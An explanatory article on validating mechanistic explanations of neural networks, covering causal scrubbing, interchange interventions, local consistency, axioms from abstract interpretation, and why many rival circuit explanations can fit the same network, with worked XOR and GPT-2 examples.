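Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It explains an average over a dataset, usually the network's average loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.

1. Write the network as a graph of computations that ends with the loss. Write the explanation as a smaller graph, and match each of its nodes to a node of the network. Every connection in the explanation must also exist in the network.
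2. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
3. Start at the output and work backwards. For each node that matters according to the explanation, draw a new input on which the explanation's variable has the same value as on the reference input. The new input becomes the reference for the nodes that feed into this one.
4. For nodes that don't matter, take the activations from an input drawn at random.
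5. Run the network forward on this patchwork of activations and record the loss. Repeat many times and average.

The score is the share of performance recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly permuting the correct answers among the inputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to $L_{\text{shuffled}}$. The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it isn't the fraction of the network that someone has understood.

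The handmade network for hierarchical equality passes this test under the explanation that $h_1,h_2$ carry left equality and $h_3,h_4$ carry right equality. For the reference input (A,A,B,C), scrubbing might take $h_1,h_2$ from (D,D,A,E) and $h_3,h_4$ from (B,F,A,E). The distances are then $l=0$ and $r=4$, so $y=0.04$ and the answer is still "false". With six letters, no permitted replacement changes any answer.

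Suppose someone claims instead that only left equality matters. Scrubbing then takes $h_3,h_4$ from a random input. With letters drawn at random, the network still gets 72% of the answers right, but shuffled answers would match 60% of the time because most answers are "true". Measured by error rate, scrubbing recovers only 31% of the performance.

Every replacement in scrubbing keeps the explanation's own variables at their old values, so the prediction is always that nothing changes. This removes the need to run the algorithm and compare its output with the network's, which is convenient when the network's output is a loss and the explanation's values are only true or false. But an explanation in which every node stores everything it receives gets a perfect score without explaining anything, because no two different inputs agree on any of its variables and so scrubbing can't replace anything.

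When researchers say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the particular input. The network might still break if someone deleted it. Redwood Research therefore prefers to replace the component's activations with its activations from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages. This resampling keeps the component's usual range of activations and removes only their connection to the input.

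The first experiment used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Adding an account of where the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88% recovered, adding one for the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis has more chances to fail because it permits more replacements, which here drew on up to 51 different inputs in one run.

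The second experiment was on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has now reached "A", they make "B" a more likely prediction. The standard simple account of these heads recovered 35% of the performance of a two-layer attention-only model. Redwood Research raised this to 86% with an account in which the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information can travel by some additional routes.

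Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later described the work's core contribution as negative results about interpretability. He thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Redwood Research gave up its interpretability work a few months after publication. A reply to his review noted that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under scrubbing, which is compatible with his view because the modular addition network is a toy model.

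### Errors that cancel

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small graphs whose workings they knew. For a graph that adds four digits, they tried all 24 possible orders of addition, and the scrubbed loss rose as the proposed order got further from the real one. They also found false explanations that pass the test.

The simplest example uses XOR. The network returns the first bit instead of computing XOR. The false explanation is that it returns the second bit, so scrubbing may replace any input with another that has the same second bit.

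| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, although the error changes on every input. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% recovered, but shuffled answers also give 0.5, so strictly the formula gives 0/0. Their second example, which avoids this problem, is a network that adds up some digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1, but always gets a total 2 too high. The false explanation leaves out the last number. Scrubbing changes the error to 0 a quarter of the time and to 4 another quarter of the time, and leaves it at 2 otherwise. The average therefore stays at 2, compared with 6 for random labels.

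IIA would reveal the flaw in the XOR explanation, because "the second bit" disagrees with the network on two of the four ordinary inputs. Causal scrubbing could also compare losses input by input instead of averaging them. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers defended averages, arguing that networks contain random interference that a good account of why a network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce.

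He also suggested a fix that still uses the average. If an explanation is true, any selection of the replacements it permits should be harmless, so an adversary may choose the selection that makes the explanation look worst. In the XOR case, the adversary could forbid replacements when the second bit is 0 and allow them when it is 1. The errors become 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the explanation fails. This seems to be the better test, though it requires searching for the damaging selection.

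### Explanations that pass one test and fail another

Causal scrubbing and IIA both judge an explanation by what comes out at the end. Locally consistent abstraction, a test that Erik Jenner proposed, compares the network and the algorithm one step at a time. Each variable $X$ of the algorithm has a matching node $\Pi_X$ in the network and a function $\tau_X$ that translates the node's activation into a value of $X$. If $f_X$ and $f_{\Pi_X}$ are the mechanisms that compute the two from their parents (the variables that feed into them), the condition is

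$$f_X\big(\tau(\text{parents of } \Pi_X)\big) = \tau_X\big(f_{\Pi_X}(\text{parents of } \Pi_X)\big).$$

Translating the network's state into the algorithm's and then taking a step in the algorithm must give the same result as taking a step in the network and then translating. Researchers can learn the translations and use any that meet this condition and leave the output unchanged.

Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compare these tests in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. A true causal abstraction always passes both IIA and local consistency. Beyond that, Jenner et al. think that for each test, some explanations pass it but fail another, though they hadn't written down a counterexample for every pair.

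In their most detailed example, a network contains five copies of the same check, $5 \le x \le 10$, and outputs their majority verdict. In the false explanation, two copies check only $x \ge 5$, two check only $x \le 10$, the fifth checks both, and the output is "true" if at least four checks succeed.

| Base input | Activations copied from $x=7$ | True copies in network | Network | True checks in explanation | Explanation |
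|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 5 | true | 5 | true |
| 1 | none | 0 | false | 2 | false |
| 1 | one "$x \ge 5$" copy | 1 | false | 3 | false |
| 1 | both "$x \ge 5$" copies | 2 | false | 4 | true |

Swapping one variable from any input to any other never makes the two outputs differ. Early versions of the interchange test swapped one variable at a time, so they would have given this explanation a perfect score. Current versions also allow swapping two at once, which reveals the mistake.

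Causal scrubbing also catches it by replacing everything together. Suppose the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, equally often, so that the network outputs "true" a third of the time. For the reference input 7, scrubbing may take an "$x \ge 5$" copy from 7 or 18 and an "$x \le 10$" copy from 1 or 7. Each of these four copies is true half the time, and the fifth is always true. A majority requires at least two of the four to be true, which happens in 11 cases out of 16. For the references 1 and 18, at most two copies are true, so the output is always "false". The scrubbed average is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac{11}{16} = \tfrac{11}{48}$, or 0.23 instead of 0.33.

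When a network duplicates a mechanism, an explanation that omits one copy can pass the local test but fall short on the other two. Suppose a network copies its input bit $x$ into two neurons, $u$ and $v$, and outputs their average. Consider the explanation that the output equals $u$, with no mention of $v$. On every ordinary run $u$ and $v$ are equal, so each step is correct and the explanation is locally consistent. It would fail if the researcher drew the values of $u$ and $v$ from different inputs, which the test also permits. If an interchange intervention copies the value of $u$ from the run on $x=1$ into the run on $x=0$, the network outputs one half, but the explanation predicts 1. Causal scrubbing randomises $v$ and recovers half of the performance.

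The verdicts reverse when the explanation contains a mechanism that isn't there. Suppose a hidden neuron computes AND of two bits, but the output is 0 whatever happens. Someone explains the neuron as OR. No intervention can change the output, so IIA and causal scrubbing give perfect scores. Local consistency fails because AND is 0 on both (0,0) and (0,1), whereas OR is 0 on one and 1 on the other, and no function can translate one value into two. (The input bits have to keep their meaning here. If the translation could exchange 0 and 1 in the inputs as well, AND would turn into OR.)

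| Explanation | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node stores all it receives | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Different jobs for five identical copies | passes with single swaps only | fails | fails | fails |
| One of two averaged copies | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| OR for a neuron that computes AND and has no effect | passes | passes | fails | fails |

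Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it treats each route from a node to the output separately. If a node feeds into several others, scrubbing can give it a different value on each route, whereas ordinary interventions give it a single value. Scrubbing can therefore create combinations of activations that the interchange test never produces, but the computation needed for one run can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

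The local test is also less sensitive to small errors, since they can't build up. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers. An explanation that uses the same equations with 32-bit numbers is almost perfect at every step, but after enough steps its predictions are completely wrong. An explanation can therefore score low on an end-to-end test even when it seems to capture the mechanism.

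Jenner doubts that the strictest test is always the best one. If someone only cares about ordinary inputs, it is unclear whether a second copy of a mechanism is "important for the output". Interventions can also mislead when a mechanism is duplicated. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that counterfactual methods don't effectively capture several causes that are each sufficient alone. If the two-neuron network returned the larger of $u$ and $v$ instead of the average, then setting either neuron to 0 on $x=1$ would have no effect, and one might conclude that neither matters. The second copy clearly belongs in the explanation if someone wants to predict what happens after the network is damaged.

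### Axioms borrowed from program analysis

Checking only an explanation's output allows it to describe mechanisms the network doesn't have, while checking only its individual steps misses how errors accumulate. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require both checks. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by tracking an approximation of what they do, such as the signs of numbers instead of their exact values.

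They divide the network $t$ into components $t_1, \dots, t_n$ that run in sequence, and the explanation $h$ into the same number of components $h_1, \dots, h_n$. An abstraction function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after component $i$ into features that a person can read. A concretisation function $\gamma_i$ goes the other way and produces activations from features. Write $t_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ components and $t_{>i}$ for the rest. For inputs $x$ drawn from a chosen distribution, each of the following must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every $i$:

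$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{1. Prefix equivalence:} && \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\\
&\text{2. Component equivalence:} && \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))\\
&\text{3. Prefix replaceability:} && t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))\\
&\text{4. Component replaceability:} && t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))
\end{aligned}$$

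Axiom 2 is essentially local consistency with a tolerance for error. Axiom 1 requires that the explanation, when run from the start, agree with the network's internal state at each stage. Axioms 3 and 4 require that the network's final answer be preserved when the explanation's result, or that of one of its components, is put back into the network.

Good components don't guarantee a good whole. If each of ten components errs on a different tenth of the inputs, the explanation as a whole could be wrong on all of them, which is why Axiom 1 isn't redundant. The AND neuron with no effect would pass Axioms 3 and 4 under the OR explanation but fail the first two. Palumbo and colleagues make the same criticism of IIA and causal scrubbing, neither of which directly compares internal states. (They also propose two further axioms, about compiling the explanation back into a network, but don't test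 them.)

Their main case study is a two-layer transformer they trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The transformer reached 99.76% accuracy on test data.

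Their explanation has three components. The first block reads the clauses, since the second literal in each clause attends mostly to itself and its partner. The second block then evaluates the formula under different assignments, using 34 of its 512 hidden neurons. The output layer outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active. The explanation has two versions of when a neuron is active. In the simple version, it is active if the formula is true under any assignment on a certain list. The complicated version uses a decision tree instead, because certain neurons are less active when the formula is true under some assignments.

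The table gives the error rate $\varepsilon$ for each axiom, as an upper bound at 95% confidence.

| Component | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Neurons, simple version | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Neurons, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Output, after simple version | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
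| Output, after decision trees | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

A test of final answers alone would favor the simple version, which is wrong on 0.3% of formulas instead of 1.3%, but that version is considerably worse at predicting which neurons are active. Even the decision trees get the internal state wrong on up to 18% of formulas, though one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure, so the error rate for a typical neuron is lower.

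The low replaceability errors depend on the value that $\gamma$ assigns to active neurons. When the explanation labels a neuron as active, Palumbo and colleagues set its activation to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without this amplification, the errors rise to 0.135 for the simple version and 0.249 for the decision trees. So the network probably uses some information about how strongly neurons fire that a list of which ones are on or off leaves out.

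The choice of $\alpha$ matters just as much. Palumbo and colleagues also tested the known explanation of modular addition, in which the network combines waves. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same effects downstream. When they instead rounded the states to one decimal place, the second component failed on every input. The first choice makes an internal check depend heavily on the output again, and they acknowledge that it weakens Axioms 1 and 2 as checks on internal behaviour.

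### A puzzle about restricted inputs

All these tests are relative to a set of inputs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* uses a tiny network to argue that, because of this, a causal abstraction can misidentify the cause. The network has two input bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It copies $X_1$ to a hidden variable $X_3$ and from there to the output $X_5$. $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0,0) and (1,1).

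The proposed algorithm is a chain $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$ that copies its input to its output. The alignment matches $Y_2$ to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to $X_5$, but it matches $Y_1$ to the wrong bit, $X_2$. On (0,0), setting $X_3$ to 1 in the network gives $(X_2,X_3,X_5) = (0,1,1)$, and setting $Y_2$ to 1 in the algorithm gives the same values. The other interventions on the hidden variable match too, so the algorithm counts as a valid abstraction. But on the new input (1,0), the network gives $(0,1,1)$ and the algorithm gives $(0,0,0)$.

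The puzzle's author believes the problem also affects similar definitions, including the one by Geiger and colleagues. Causal scrubbing has a version of it too. Redwood Research concedes that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit exactly the same replacements.

One commenter replied that this is unavoidable, because for any explanation and any set of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. The author agreed but said the puzzle is that the algorithm misdescribes the mechanism even on the original two inputs. That distinction seems right, since the commenter's second network contains a special case that no run on the old inputs would trigger, whereas here one can already see from the wiring that $X_2$ doesn't reach the output.

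Another commenter suggested adding a condition to the explanation, here $X_1 = X_2$. Networks do learn mechanisms that work only on typical inputs, and it is reasonable to want explanations of those. The author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct, but the explanation still identifies the wrong bit as the cause. This is also right, though the condition usefully warns people not to apply the explanation to (1,0).

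The puzzle is less general than its author suggests, because it arises only if researchers never intervene on the inputs separately. Setting $X_2$ to 1 on the input (0,0) leaves the network's output at 0, but the algorithm predicts 1. If the two bits were hidden variables that always agreed, an ordinary interchange intervention would reject the alignment in the same way, using only activations from (0,0) and (1,1). For input bits, the same intervention amounts to running the network on (0,1), which is outside the permitted set. To learn which of two perfectly correlated input variables is the cause, a researcher therefore has to test the network on examples where they differ, even if such examples never occur in the data.

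## When several explanations fit the same network

If two input bits always agree, no ordinary run of a network can show which of them the network copies. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together determine a single set of parameter values. Suppose a model predicts a person's wage as $(\alpha+\beta)$ times their years of schooling. Enough data will determine the sum $\alpha+\beta$, but more data of the same kind won't determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. If the sum is 4, then $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$ fit exactly as well as $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=2$.

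Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, by which they mean that only one explanation passes a fixed set of standards. They count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. People often explain one thing at several levels of detail or for several purposes, and don't expect those explanations to match. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by fixing the goal and the standards in advance.

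### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers look for mechanistic explanations in two main ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts ("where-then-what"). Others propose an algorithm and then search the network for it ("what-then-where"), as in DAS. Nobody can try every candidate in a language model, so a researcher who has found one good explanation doesn't know how many others would have passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could try every candidate.

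Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR. To find circuits, they deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and ran what was left as a network on its own. To interpret a circuit, they worked forward from the inputs and looked for a logic gate that fit each neuron. A gate fits if some threshold splits the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's output on every run. For the other strategy, they took two formulas for XOR, assigned the formulas' intermediate gates to neurons in every possible way, and measured IIA.

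| What they counted | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | no errors when run alone | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit | a matching gate for every neuron | 535.8 on average |
| Algorithms aligned with the network | IIA of 1 | both of the two tried |
| Locations for those algorithms | IIA of 1 | 159 in total |

That makes 45,543 interpreted circuits and 159 located algorithms for a network with six hidden neurons. The number of interpretations is an undercount because the search did not include interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons.

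The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on simple logic gates and excluded those in which they found no explanation. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of located algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one located algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

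Better training doesn't remove the problem. Training to a very low loss reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits. The full network has at least as many, because each of these can be attached to the intact earlier layers.

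### Two readings of one circuit

The counts don't measure how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in an XOR network, so we can compare them. The circuit has neurons $p$ and $q$ in the first hidden layer and $u$ and $v$ in the second. In two of the interpretations, $p$ means "not both inputs are 1", $q$ means "neither input is 1", $u$ means "if $p$ then $q$", and $v$ means "$p$ or $q$". These two differ only in the output neuron, which computes "not $u$" in one and "$v$ and not $u$" in the other.

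| Input | $p$ | $q$ | $u$ | $v$ | "not $u$" | "$v$ and not $u$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two readings disagree only when $u$ and $v$ are both 0, which no input produces. Méloux and colleagues matched gates to activations on ordinary runs, so both readings pass. A researcher could produce the missing state with an interchange intervention, copying $v$ from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,1). The output should stay 1 under the "not $u$" reading and become 0 under the "$v$ and not $u$" reading, so the result would eliminate one of them. Méloux and colleagues didn't run this intervention.

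Much of the multiplicity therefore comes from a weak test. In this same network, Méloux and colleagues found 114,230 interpreted circuits but only 12 located algorithms with perfect IIA. (The two searches cover different candidates, so only the rough contrast matters.)

The 12 explanations include duplicates. For example, one formula computes "not both, and at least one", and another computes "not (both or neither)". Where the first assigns "at least one" to a neuron, the second assigns "neither" to the same neuron with 0 and 1 exchanged. The two are the same explanation in different words, so no experiment could distinguish them. All 12 pair up this way, leaving six distinct explanations.

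Some of the six fail a slightly stricter test, which swaps both variables at once. "Not both, and at least one" has two locations. In both, the middle neuron of the first hidden layer carries "not both", but "at least one" can be in either the left neuron or the right one. The two locations conflict when the left neuron has its activation from (0,1) and the other two have theirs from (0,0). Copying only the left neuron from (0,1) into (0,0) produces this state, and the output must be 1 because the left location has a perfect IIA. Copying the middle and right neurons from (0,0) into (0,1) produces the same state, but if those neurons carried the algorithm's two variables, the output would have to be 0. So the right location fails, and the mirror-image argument rules out the left one. Both scored perfectly because this version of IIA swaps one variable at a time. Letting the left and right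 neurons carry "at least one" together would avoid the conflict.

Whether rivals matter depends on which experiments could separate them:

| Rival explanations | What they disagree about | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| "Not both, and at least one" or "not (both or neither)", in the same neurons | only which value to call 1 | nothing |
| $v$ is "$p$ or $q$" or $v$ is just $p$, where the output is "not $u$" | $v$ when $p=0$ and $q=1$ | copying $p$ from (1,1) into (0,0) and reading $v$; the output is the same either way |
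| The output is "not $u$" or "$v$ and not $u$" | the output when $u=v=0$ | copying $v$ from (1,1) into (0,1) |
| $p$ is "not both" and $q$ is "neither", or the reverse | which neuron detects which condition | copying $p$ from (0,1) into (0,0) |

The last row is possible because each of these neurons has three activation levels, for zero, one or two inputs equal to 1, and the threshold can go in either gap between them. The patch leaves the output at 0 on the original reading and changes it to 1 on the reversed reading.

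### Rivals in language models

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might behave differently. Several papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in language models, though they differ on how serious it is.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied indirect object identification (IOI) in the language model GPT-2. The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a circuit that performs the task on its own, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every example right and shared only 96 connections. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and they still found good circuits when they excluded any one of the three.

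Chen and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that several mechanisms support the task side by side when the model runs normally. They ran each circuit with all other connections set to zero, which shows that the circuit can do the task alone but not that GPT-2 uses it. Removing the smaller circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the larger one in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. So the larger circuit doesn't work as a backup, either because the 96 connections the two circuits share are crucial or because the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is set to zero.

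Circuits can also differ without implementing different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence from five sizes of the language model Pythia, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. Yet connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected two mechanisms in these models. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits produced by different, equally defensible analysis choices were not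 functionally interchangeable.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive enumeration to pretrained models by starting from a group of only 12 neurons. The questions take two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba, and from Simba to his enemy Scar. Copying the 12 activations from the first-step question usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Of the 28 cases in which the full group changed the preferred answer, 17 had two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was initially less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs testing on new cases. Separate subsets can have the same result because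 the neurons' effects roughly add up, and when the model only slightly prefers one answer, many different small changes can reverse that preference.

### Responding to non-uniqueness

One response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one additional node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They are more hopeful about full causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every low-level state and give a causal reason for leaving a component out. Results from the XOR network support this view, since swapping two variables together eliminated explanations that had passed with perfect scores.

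In Yavuz's example, setting 12 neurons in a language model to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and the experiment provided no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital, such as Paris.

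Adding criteria doesn't always leave exactly one explanation, and sometimes it leaves none. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) requires that a task's circuits recur across examples and be specific to that task. Circuits built from whole components recurred but weren't specific, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, while circuits built from single neurons were specific but didn't recur. Replacing examples with equivalent ones can also yield a substantially different circuit, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees of stability. Stability is useful, but a stable method can consistently return the wrong circuit.

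Another response is to accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. The rewordings of XOR fit this analogy well. The explanations "not $u$" and "$v$ and not $u$" fit it poorly, because they make opposite predictions about an experiment that anyone with the network can run, and the result would rule out at least one of them.

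The pragmatic response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute over whether DAS misrepresents mechanisms, in which its defenders replied that its explanations still meet these two goals. This is reasonable if the user states which behaviour and which kinds of control matter. Any of the rival explanations correctly predicts the XOR network's answers to its four inputs. But someone who plans to switch off $v$ needs to know which reading is right, because under one nothing happens and under the other the network stops answering 1. Requiring control therefore brings back most of the interventional tests. The pragmatic response drops only the requirement to choose between explanations that no relevant experiment can distinguish, which seems right.

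### Whether two networks share an explanation

Non-uniqueness also complicates the reverse question. If each of two networks has many valid explanations, comparing one explanation of each proves little.

One could instead compare circuits, as Sun (2025) did in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* for a single model, Gemma 2 2B, on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in the number of digits. For each kind, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much removing each one hurt performance, and counted two circuits as equivalent if the correlation between their rankings met a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 circuits were equivalent. At 0.6 there were roughly five groups, and as the threshold approached 1, every circuit became its own group. Whether circuits count as equivalent therefore depends largely on the chosen threshold. The Pythia results also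 show that circuits can differ in structure while computing the same thing.

Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare all the ways of carrying out an explanation. They treat a circuit as a causal model that reproduces the network's output on a task, and an interpretation $A$ as a simpler causal model that abstracts the circuit. An implementation of $A$ is any circuit on the same variables that $A$ abstracts, under some alignment from a permitted class $\Pi$. Write $\Pi^{-1}(A)$ for the set of all implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent if their sets of implementations are the same, and the distance between them is

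$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=d_{\mathrm H}\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\,\Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big).$$

Here $d_{\mathrm H}$ is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. If the permitted alignments can swap 0 and 1, the two wordings of XOR have the same implementations, so the distance between them is zero, as it should be.

The definition of equivalence needs a fixed level of detail. Without one, any two networks with the same outputs share the explanation "it maps these inputs to these outputs", and Sun and Toneva prove that equivalence then means only that the outputs are equal. They also have to restrict the alignments, because alignment is nearly vacuous without restrictions.

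Nobody can list all implementations of an unknown interpretation, so they estimate equivalence with a measure called congruity:

1. For each of the two networks, find components that don't affect the task, and disable or alter some of them. The result is a variant that should share the original's explanation.
2. Run the networks on the same inputs and record their hidden activations, which Sun and Toneva call representations. Measure the distance $d_{\text{repr}}$ between two networks by how badly a linear map turns one network's representations into the other's, in whichever direction is worse.
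3. Check whether each original is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. Repeat for $n$ rounds, which gives $2n$ comparisons, and let $s$ be the number in which it is.
4. Congruity is $1-|s/n-1|$.

If the networks share an explanation, the other network should be closer about as often as the variant, so $s\approx n$ and congruity is near 1. If the variant is always closer, $s=2n$ and congruity is 0. If it is closer in 13 of the 20 comparisons across ten rounds, congruity is 0.7. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, since a variant with a few disabled components may be closest simply because it is nearly the same network.

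Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect $d_{\text{repr}}$ to $d_{\text{interp}}$. If two interpretations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then

$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{d_{\text{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1},$$

where $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the networks' outputs, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ bound the error in converting linearly between each network's layers and its output, and $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ limits how much a change in the circuit can change the representations. The bound is meant to show that very different representations imply different explanations. But a lemma in the paper's appendix proves, under the same assumptions, that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is never greater than $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and the bound rules nothing out. (An upper bound in the other direction is informative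 only if the implementations of each interpretation are close together.) The case for congruity rests on the experiments.

In the most convincing experiment, Sun and Toneva knew which program each network implemented. They wrote six programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, then compiled the programs into transformers and trained 100 varied implementations of each. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. Congruity was high between networks that shared a program and low between those that didn't. It also reflected partial similarity, averaging 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

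They then measured congruity for IOI in pretrained models. Earlier circuit studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use one circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the circuit studies, but models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use for this task. If the result does reflect the algorithm, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. They would still have to find the explanation by other means, because it can't be worked out from congruity.

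The last experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and no different for articles and prepositions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva had expected to depend mainly on grammar. They chose these groups by intuition, so the result is better evidence that GPT-2 uses different processes to predict different tokens than that it predicts a full stop by identifying parts of speech.

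## When the test passes explanations it should reject

Each of the competing explanations of the XOR network matched something about how its neurons behave. A test has a more serious fault if it accepts almost any explanation of almost any system. Philosophers found this fault in an early theory of computation, and causal abstraction can have it too.

### Rocks and walls that compute

The early theory required only a mapping under which a system's transitions match the computation's. In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam argued that almost every object would then carry out almost every computation. A rock's temperature and the motion of its atoms keep changing, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. Suppose it passes through the physical states $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ in four seconds, and consider a machine that alternates between states A and B. If A stands for "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and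 B for "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. Grouping the states differently would make the rock match a different machine. John Searle similarly argued that some pattern in the movement of a wall's molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so on the early theory the wall is running WordStar.

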